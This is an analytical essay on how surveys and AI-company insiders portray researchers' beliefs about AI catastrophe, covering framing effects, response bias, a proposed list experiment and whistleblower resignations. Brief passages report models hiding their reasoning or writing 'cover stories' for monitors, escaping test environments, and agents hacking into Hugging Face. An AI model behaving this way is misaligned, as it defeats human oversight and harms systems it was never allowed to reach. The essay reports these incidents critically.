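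A respondent could believe the 5 per cent and still worry more about other things, even though 5 per cent of eight billion lives is 400 million. People don't rank their worries by expected deaths. They may worry most about what is near, what they understand, or what they could help prevent. Many respondents may also have put little trust in the figure they wrote.

The two groups of researchers gave similar answers to similar questions. AI Impacts also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion, at 79 per cent. Misinformation also ranked first, at 77 per cent, when UCL's respondents chose from a list of possible harms, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*.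 Both groups were also fairly optimistic. In the AI Impacts survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. In UCL's, 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI, and 9 per cent saw more risks than benefits.

O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, about 41 per cent of whom saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 per cent of the public. A newspaper could truthfully quote one of these scientists as either optimistic or worried about AI.

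### The dispute over framing

Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had compared doomsday scenarios to science fiction in 2015, was invited to take the AI Impacts survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine that could outperform people at every task. Dietterich thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and wanted funding for research to assess each risk and benefit.

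Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen.

The survey's results allow a partial check of both objections. The assumption that bothered Dietterich appeared in a question about the long-run effects of such a machine, where respondents divided 100 per cent among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent, the same as the median for the extinction question, which did not include the assumption. The assumption therefore seems to have made little difference to the answers, although Dietterich could still object to the choice of subject.

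Van Erven's objection has more support. A separate random group of respondents estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. This is one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more probable than AI advances causing it in general. Yet the median was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the general question, as in the 2022 survey. Naming a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine, which suggests that many respondents had no settled figure in mind.

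Forecasts of AI's abilities were just as sensitive to wording. Respondents gave machines a 50 per cent chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every *occupation*, they gave 2116, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues report these gaps and cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other improbable events. The 5 per cent median is therefore good evidence that many researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously, but it is not a reliable estimate of how likely extinction is.

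O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as forecasters, because a single probability hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. But their own question also limited the answers. Each person could name only one main worry, so a danger that everyone ranked second would have scored zero.

They then overclaim by calling the 3 per cent result a "corrective" to the attention that AI safety gives to speculative risks, and by taking it as a sign that researchers see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. Yet 51 per cent of the same respondents agreed that AGI, which the survey did not define, is inevitable. The 3 per cent result shows that existential risk is not most researchers' main worry, but not that most of them consider the risk negligible.

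### Smaller and newer surveys

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 per cent of the 1,090 who received an email. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since a person can take a danger seriously and still think that campaigners exaggerate it.

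Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Many arguments that advanced AI would be hard to control depend heavily on this idea. According to the paper's abstract, only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of it. This conflicts with the detailed results, in which 63 per cent had either never heard of the idea or only heard of it, and the other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. On either figure, most of the experts did not know the idea well.

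The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned. Field concludes that AI safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. But people who are not worried have little reason to read about AI safety, so lack of concern may equally explain the lack of knowledge. Field also recruited most of the survey's safety researchers, about ten people, from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to. These recruits had studied the arguments and found them convincing, which strengthens the correlation. Still, the result suggests that some researchers may publicly dismiss AI risk because they have never looked closely at the arguments, rather than out of fear for their reputations or considered judgement.

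AAAI asked its members about capability rather than danger. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 per cent of the 475 who responded thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. The survey also found that 77 per cent prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI. Public promises of AGI through scaling alone therefore did not represent the views of most of these researchers. But a member could doubt scaling and still expect AGI soon by some other method. Symbolic AI also long dominated AAAI, so AAAI's members may be more likely than other researchers to think that current methods lack something.

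*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, reports how 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. The experts included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Assuming that governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. It fell to 12 per cent when the experts assumed practical, cost-effective precautions.

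These figures sound far more alarming than the 5 per cent from AI Impacts, but "catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count. The panel was also partly self-selected. About 160 members were invited directly or nominated by colleagues, and the rest came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues warn that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts.

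The panelists also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth for concern but only twentieth for severity. As in the two large surveys, questions about concern and severity produced different rankings. The panel's two rankings are not exactly comparable, because everyone chose three concerns but only people with relevant expertise rated the severity of each risk.

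In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, launched a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good prediction records. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast it would progress. The first report wrongly said that the average expert gave "rapid" progress by 2030 a 23 per cent probability. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording after a reader pointed this out.

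Later rounds asked the panel some of the same questions again. The eighth, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, returned to a 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Following one panel makes it easier to tell whether forecasters changed their minds or different people replied. The panel also forecast what would happen if AI progressed at different speeds. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that cybercrime losses by 2031 would be about 52 per cent higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Such questions help separate disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about how dangerous it would then be, two things that a single probability of disaster combines.

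Researchers may have become more worried since the two large surveys, which both predate the first reasoning models. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. In 2023, 35 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents thought slower progress would be best for humanity's future, while 38 per cent preferred faster progress. The new survey and the 2023 one reached different people and asked different questions, so the size of any change is uncertain.

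### Who does not answer

Non-response bias is the error that occurs when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. As with a shared bias, a larger sample does not remove it.

Self-selection can shift survey results, and a public event on AI risk at Harvard is an extreme case. The organizers asked the audience a version of AI Impacts' extinction question. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The paper attributes the gap between this and AI Impacts' result partly to who chose to attend, and also to changes in the question and two years of progress in AI.

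The AI Impacts team tried to limit this bias by offering $50, sending several reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". But the invitations linked to earlier surveys and named the organisations involved, so recipients could guess what else the survey covered. Vague wording also stops helping once people read the questions, as Dietterich's refusal shows.

The team also used public information to compare 369 people who responded with 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61 per cent as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she rarely answers emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suggested to Scientific American that junior people, who get less email, were more likely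 to reply, which is consistent with the citation figures.

The shortage of eminent and industry researchers may not have mattered much. Citation counts had no significant effect on forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median probability of extinction was 5 per cent in both academia and industry. Enthusiasts for the subject did not dominate either, since only about 10 per cent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. But this comparison covers only careers, so it cannot show whether highly cited researchers who declined, as Dietterich did, disagree with equally cited researchers who replied.

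The table shows which results could hold even if response bias were serious. Its calculations assume that people who would give a certain answer were either three times as likely as others to respond or a third as likely.

| | Share in the survey | True share if three times as likely to respond | True share if a third as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gave extinction or disempowerment 5 per cent or more (AI Impacts)** | 50% | 25% | 75% |
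| **Named existential risk as their main worry (UCL)** | 3.4% | 1.2% | 9.6% |

UCL's main finding holds in both cases, despite the lower response rate, because existential risk remains the main worry of only a small minority. The AI Impacts result is more sensitive to bias. If the bias were this large, the share of the field that gives extinction at least a 5 per cent chance could be a quarter or three-quarters.

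### Signs of respectability

If researchers say what they believe, their employer should make little difference to their answers. The surveys give this some support. Academic and industry researchers gave the same median probability of extinction, although their employers have different interests. UCL found some differences. Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI, and almost none of them named environmental harm as their main worry, compared with 2 per cent of university researchers. Both differences suit an AI company's interests. But 7 per cent of company researchers named hype, compared with 4 per cent of university researchers, which is hard to explain as loyalty to an employer that benefits from hype.

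Researchers at different employers could give very different answers without anyone hiding an opinion. People who think AI does more harm than good may avoid jobs at AI companies, and people who work there may come to share their colleagues' views.

Another AI Impacts result suggests why some researchers might keep quiet about AI risk. About 55 per cent of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher who privately gives extinction a 5 per cent chance, but thinks most people who worry about it are confused, may stay silent to avoid being taken for one of them. But AI Impacts did not ask respondents whether they had ever kept quiet for this reason.

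Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that its writers privately ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and that nearly all name a deadly pathogen made with AI's help. In public, the leaders express this worry "in more careful ways". The difference seems to be in tone, because the heads of several leading AI companies had signed an open letter about AI and biological weapons the month before. Axios doesn't say how many of these conversations it had, and company leaders are a small and unusual part of the field.

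Some researchers are willing to attach their names to such concerns. Many members of the Delphi panel are named as co-authors of the study, though their individual ratings remain anonymous. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI research. The list of signatories does not show whether other colleagues agreed but kept quiet.

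None of these surveys compares what people say in private with what they say in public. The promise of anonymity encourages candour, but it also prevents anyone from matching a person's answers to their speeches or interviews. A survey could ask respondents whether they say in public what they believe, but those who don't might not admit it. Some may also doubt that their answers are anonymous. AI Impacts sent each person a private link and arranged a payment, so a cautious respondent might have wondered whether someone could trace the answers.

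### The list experiment

A list experiment can estimate how many people hold a sensitive opinion without revealing who they are. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The control group sees a short list of harmless statements, and each person reports how many are true of them but not which ones. For AI researchers, the list might be:

- I reviewed a conference paper last year.
- I have worked in more than one country.
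- I write code most days.
- I have taught an undergraduate course.

The other group sees the same list with one sensitive statement added, such as "I think there is at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction". Someone who answers "three" has not revealed whether the sensitive statement is one of the three.

Because respondents were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with about the same number of harmless statements on average. Any difference between the averages must then come from the added statement. If the control group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the other group with 2.4, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30 per cent of the second group hold the sensitive view.

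To find out how much people hide, researchers could ask two more random groups the sensitive question directly. One group would answer anonymously, and the other would know that their answers would appear under their names. Suppose that 30 per cent agree in the list experiment, 22 per cent agree anonymously and 12 per cent agree on the record. About 8 per cent would then be hiding the opinion even in an anonymous survey, and another 10 per cent only in public. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so the gaps between them would measure preference falsification across the field, which ordinary surveys cannot do. The experiment would not reveal which individuals are hiding the opinion.

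The experiment should also test the opposite of the sensitive statement, because a researcher at an AI safety organisation may find it harder to say "I think the danger of extinction is greatly exaggerated" than to say the reverse. Testing both statements could show whether researchers in some parts of the field hide worry, and those in others hide doubt, to stay respectable.

The method assumes that people count honestly and that the added statement doesn't change how they answer the harmless ones. It also doesn't protect anyone who would affirm all five statements, because their count reveals that they hold the sensitive view. Designers therefore choose harmless statements so that few people would affirm all of them or deny all of them.

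The estimates are also imprecise, because the harmless statements add random variation. Suppose that each group has 500 people and that individual counts have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference is then

√(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.063

The 95 per cent margin of error is about twice that, or 12 percentage points. If the estimate were 30 per cent, the true figure could be anywhere from 18 to 42 per cent, a range too wide to detect the 8-point gap in the example. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about 3 points. The list experiment would need about 19,000 people to match that, more than four times the number of responses UCL analysed.

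A list experiment would not solve non-response bias. Random assignment makes the groups similar to each other, but everyone in them agreed to take the survey.

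## Testimony from inside the AI companies

AI company employees talk to journalists anonymously while their employers speak on the record, so journalists can sometimes compare private and public statements, which surveys cannot do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

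According to these sources, the models were difficult and perhaps impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and some thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

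Neither company denied any of this in the replies Mills quotes. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

Two dozen sources are enough to establish that the debate exists, since the reporter knows who they are and can compare their accounts, but not how many employees agree. Some of the people Axios spoke to worked at neither company. Even if 25 of them worked at the two companies, and those companies had 10,000 employees between them (an invented figure), they would be 0.25 per cent of the staff. "Many employees" is therefore the sources' impression of their colleagues, and people who attend the same meetings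 may share the same mistaken impression. Anonymity protects sources who exaggerate as well as those who are candid, and an employee losing an internal argument about a release might hope to win it in the press.

The anonymous sources said much the same about the general danger as their leaders said openly. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly quoted an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which warned that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. The anonymous sources went further by describing particular unreleased models and criticizing their own executives. They seem to have needed anonymity more to reveal company secrets and criticize their bosses than to express fear of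 AI.

### Witnesses who gave their names

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He wrote on X that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure to compete, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

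Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he kept shares in OpenAI, which could rise if alarming talk makes AI look powerful, or fall if it leads to regulation.

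He also gained sudden fame. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted that he had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting, that he had a Wikipedia article by the next day, and that he was considering a career in independent commentary. But he had little reason to expect this response. The heads of both companies had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so his message was not new. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that when other insiders gave warnings in February, the subject hardly registered in the White House or Congress. Coxon attributed the difference to timing, since AI models had recently escaped from several test environments.

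He was more careful in interviews than in his posts. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners. On X he had written that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight". Those claims went beyond the evidence, even given the rapid progress of 2026.

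Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), he considered current models low-risk. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) compared his estimate with the 10 per cent median from an AI Impacts survey question about loss of control. But that question had no ten-year limit and also counted permanent disempowerment, so Hubinger's figure is considerably more alarming.

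Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The company had long presented itself as the cautious one in AI, so a high estimate of the risk probably did him less harm there than it would have elsewhere. He could expect many of his colleagues to agree with him, whereas Shane Legg's rolled their eyes when he brought up AGI in the 2000s. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan is harder to explain as loyalty, because it reflected badly on his employer and his own field. But as the head of a research team, he also had a reason to say that the problem his team studies needs more research.

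Another Anthropic team leader, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, ignorance of the technology does not explain the concern. But this is Marks's observation about colleagues, not a count, and Anthropic's senior staff include people who founded or joined the company because they were already worried.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October and explained why in The Atlantic. He had written the safety reports for 12 product launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*,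 2026). He wanted AI companies to adopt the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

Robinson gave up a senior job and gained a national audience. After three and a half years he had probably earned some shares he could keep, so leaving may have cost him less than it would have cost a newer employee. Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, distrusts both AI's promoters and its doomsayers, and in *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* he found Robinson a useful witness. Robinson came from outside Silicon Valley and said he had joined OpenAI with much the same doubts as Marshall, but after three years there he could not rule out the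 arguments for catastrophe. Marshall also suspected that anyone who works somewhere for three years absorbs some of its assumptions. Robinson was not a programmer, so his testimony is stronger on how OpenAI prepared its launches than on what future models might do.

His 12 reports allow an unusual comparison of what a person said before and after leaving. If the reports already described the weaknesses he lists in his essay, he had been candid all along. If they didn't, he may have held back his doubts while employed, or formed them only after the failures of summer 2026.

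In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who works outside those companies, urged staff who cared about safety to quit. They would lose salaries and shares by following his advice, much more than he lost by giving it. He also stood to gain, because LawZero, the nonprofit AI safety laboratory he founded in 2025, could hire some of the people who left. His call is compatible with Hubinger's estimate of the danger, but the two men differ over whether a worried researcher does more good inside a leading company or outside it.

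### Google DeepMind on its own progress

Gieryn's theory predicts that an organisation will describe the same work differently to different audiences, and two statements from Google DeepMind look like an example. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. In a late November interview, reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said recursive self-improvement, here meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in its recent gains.

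Both statements can be true, because the first is about whether progress accelerated and the second is about what caused the progress. Suppose people and computing power once raised the index by 10 points a year without help from AI. Improvements then become harder to find, so the same effort yields only 7 points a year, and AI's help adds another 3. The index still rises by 10 points a year, but AI now accounts for 30 per cent of the gains.

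The two accounts are harder to reconcile on causes. In October, the company credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. If Kavukcuoglu was talking about the same model, he explained its success differently. But he may have meant how often the company released models, which can increase while yearly progress stays the same, or work done since the October report.

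The October report does not show that AI had contributed little to AI research, and the interview does not show that a runaway process had begun, though an outsider who read only one of them might think so. The company could clear this up by publishing its index month by month, with an estimate of how much slower its researchers would have been without AI.

### Warnings as advertising

Some skeptics think AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon anticipated this when he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". The skeptics' argument is most plausible if the warnings are sincere. Investors pay for capability, and a product that might overpower humanity must be very capable. Warnings about future models need not scare customers away from current ones. They also make the company look responsible, and rules written in response may burden smaller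 rivals more. Investors can therefore favour companies whose leaders sincerely fear their own technology, and those companies will then hire people who share the fear, so market rewards would amplify sincere warnings.

Some evidence fits this account. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* describes a paper in which Anthropic staff argued that AI was approaching recursive self-improvement and that people could lose meaningful oversight of its development. Anthropic also disclosed that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. A regulator might read that figure as a warning, while a software company might read it as a reason to buy Claude, so nobody can separate the warning from the advertisement from the wording alone.

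A better test is how much the speaker loses by giving the warning. Someone who does not believe a warning will give it only if they gain more from appearing to have a powerful product than they lose by giving the warning. That loss is often close to zero, because the speaker only has to talk. But if a company gives up $3 billion in sales to support a warning that adds $1 billion to its value, advertising cannot be the reason.

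Resignations and delayed releases are attempts to show that a warning is sincere by giving something up. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, and in early October it shelved a later version that had failed its own safety tests. The companies also have reasons to reassure people. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the companies had to persuade investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Admitting that a model is dangerous may bring publicity, but it can also invite regulation and lawsuits.

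The two companies' actions that August also fit the advertising theory poorly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described Anthropic, whose brand depends more on caution, as saying that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI, however, slowed down. A company in Anthropic's place that used fear mainly to sell its products would have had reason to say that it needed to pause, though OpenAI may have had the more dangerous model.

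These costs were often smaller than they looked. Astra was public by 9 September, about a month after news of the delay. OpenAI had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, and told reporters so at a briefing about one of its mathematical breakthroughs. A company can also profit from a model it does not sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release "Model 2" but used it "heavily" for coding and for generating data. Anthropic said it routinely trained exploratory models it did not intend to release, so withholding this one was not a sacrifice for safety.

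Making a sacrifice to give a warning is also evidence only of sincerity. People who do so may still believe more than the evidence supports. Coxon's lost shares show that he was probably not promoting Anthropic, but not that AI will soon be able to kill everyone. Likewise, a delay over hacking abilities supports a claim about hacking, which testers can check, but lends little support to a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

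### Who leaves, who speaks and who stays

Coxon and Robinson left because they were worried and wanted to say so, so their views can't be taken as typical of AI company staff. An employee who thinks the risks are under control has little reason to announce it. Many others leave without publicly explaining why. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed four people from ethics, safety and alignment posts who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. People also change jobs for money, family or better work, so an outsider who counts every such departure as a protest will overestimate how alarmed staff are, but counting only those who publish essays may underestimate it.

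Shares give employees a strong reason to stay quiet, especially just before a company goes public. When SpaceX listed its shares at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, about 400 current and former employees held stakes worth more than $100 million each, according to Fortune (2026). An early Anthropic employee might have held shares worth a comparable amount, and a public warning that led to strict regulation could have reduced their value. Owning shares may be enough to make a worried employee wait six months before speaking up, even if it doesn't lead anyone to lie.

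Companies have also used equity directly to keep former employees silent. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He gave up equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth rather than sign a promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice in May 2024, after journalists exposed it. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed the promise.

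Confidentiality still restrains employees, often legitimately, because the details of a dangerous model can help criminals or rivals. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Even if the dismissals were justified, the researchers' colleagues may have become more cautious about discussing anything that might count as sensitive. Confidentiality can also mean that the public hears insiders' opinions without the evidence behind them. Hubinger could publish a personal probability because it revealed no secrets, but an employee who had watched a particular model deceive its testers might not be free to describe it.

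These pressures do not silence everyone. By September, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed the July letter on the pace of AI research. Signing beside a thousand colleagues is safer than speaking alone, as Kuran's theory predicts, and the letter asked for tools to slow development rather than accusing any employer of recklessness. Events may also have changed people's minds. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source who described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers. One would expect sincere researchers to speak up after such an incident. But both companies were preparing to sell shares at about the same time, so the timing alone cannot rule out a commercial motive.

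An employee who doubts the danger may also keep quiet at a company whose leaders discuss extinction openly. Coxon said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing ahead, but he said this after he had left.

If many people follow Bengio's advice, testimony from insiders will become harder to interpret. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, 60 of whom are alarmed, and half of the alarmed ones resign. The 30 who leave all tell reporters that the danger is grave. With 70 researchers left, the alarmed share falls from 60 to 43 per cent, and the company could truthfully announce that most of its safety researchers are not alarmed.

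## Experiments on credibility and the comparison with climate science

Researchers who stay quiet to protect their standing assume that bold or alarming claims make a scientist less credible. Comparing people who warn about AI with people who don't cannot show whether this is true, because the two groups also differ in fame, employer and much else. An experiment can remove those differences by showing randomly assigned groups of readers different statements from the same invented scientist. The closest experiments of this kind are about climate scientists.

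### Scientists who take sides

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked American adults to read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. One of the team described the study in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. According to E Magazine's *Why Scientists Should Speak Out*, Wilson reported in the mildest version that carbon dioxide levels were rising, and in another he urged action without saying what kind. In two others he backed a specific policy, either emission limits for coal-fired power plants or more nuclear power. Readers then rated his competence, integrity and goodwill.

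Only the post about nuclear power made Wilson less credible (Pacific Standard, *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*). But only about 206 of the 1,235 participants read each post. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller loss of credibility. Simon Donner of the University of British Columbia welcomed the study, but warned scientists not to take it as "a green light" to say anything they liked (*Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017)).

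Kotcher also worked on a larger experiment that varied the subject. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) surveyed 2,453 American adults about a scientist who discussed flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The scientist either only gave information or also backed a controversial or uncontroversial solution. The team later found errors in its data and published new figures in *Correction* (2019). Compared with only giving information, backing a controversial solution changed credibility by −0.38 for flu, −0.17 for marijuana, −0.01 for climate change and +0.26 for severe weather. Only the flu and severe weather results were statistically significant.

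Much of the effect depended on whether readers thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it. In Morris's model of the adviser who fears looking biased, the audience also infers motive from a recommendation, though here that inference sometimes helped the speaker.

Advocacy also raised credibility slightly in a Dutch experiment. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 people an article by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. The neutral version only explained the benefits. In the other, the professor told readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers rated the advocate as more credible, but by at most 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Those who were less worried about climate change tended to find him less credible than the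 neutral professor. The advocate's article was also more personal, which may explain part of his advantage, and the experiment tested advice that few people strongly oppose.

These results may not carry over to AI. Surveys from 2023 to 2025 found that Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists, mainly because they worried that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences (ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*). An AI researcher who warns of danger might therefore confirm the public's distrust of the field, or seem unusually honest to people who already share the worry.

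### Admitting uncertainty

A researcher who talks about catastrophe also has to admit how little anyone knows, and may fear looking incompetent as a result. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, India's tiger population or global warming. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives their average trust on a seven-point scale.

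| | Figure only | Figure with a range | Figure with a vague caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust in the number** | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| **Trust in the writers** | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, the vague caveat lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations and the range lowered it by a negligible 0.03. They ran the fifth experiment on the BBC News website, where some readers of an article saw the unemployment rate as 3.9 per cent and others saw it with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 per cent. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians, though the 1,531 participants had chosen to answer a survey.

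Those figures described the past or present, but Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also tested forecasts. Their first study gave 10,519 people in 12 countries an estimate of the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care for COVID-19 (17 per cent, with a range of 10 to 34). A second gave 2,309 people in Britain estimates of current or future deaths. Ranges again did little harm to trust, even for forecasts, while vague caveats could reduce trust in both the number and its source.

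An AI researcher who says "between 1 and 20 per cent" may therefore lose less trust than one who says "5 per cent, but it could be higher or lower". However, both teams studied uncertainty about a number, not doubts about the quality of the evidence behind it. Estimates of extinction risk mostly raise doubts about the evidence, because they rest on arguments about systems nobody has built. A range might even mislead readers by making a personal judgement look like a measurement.

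### Headlines about extinction

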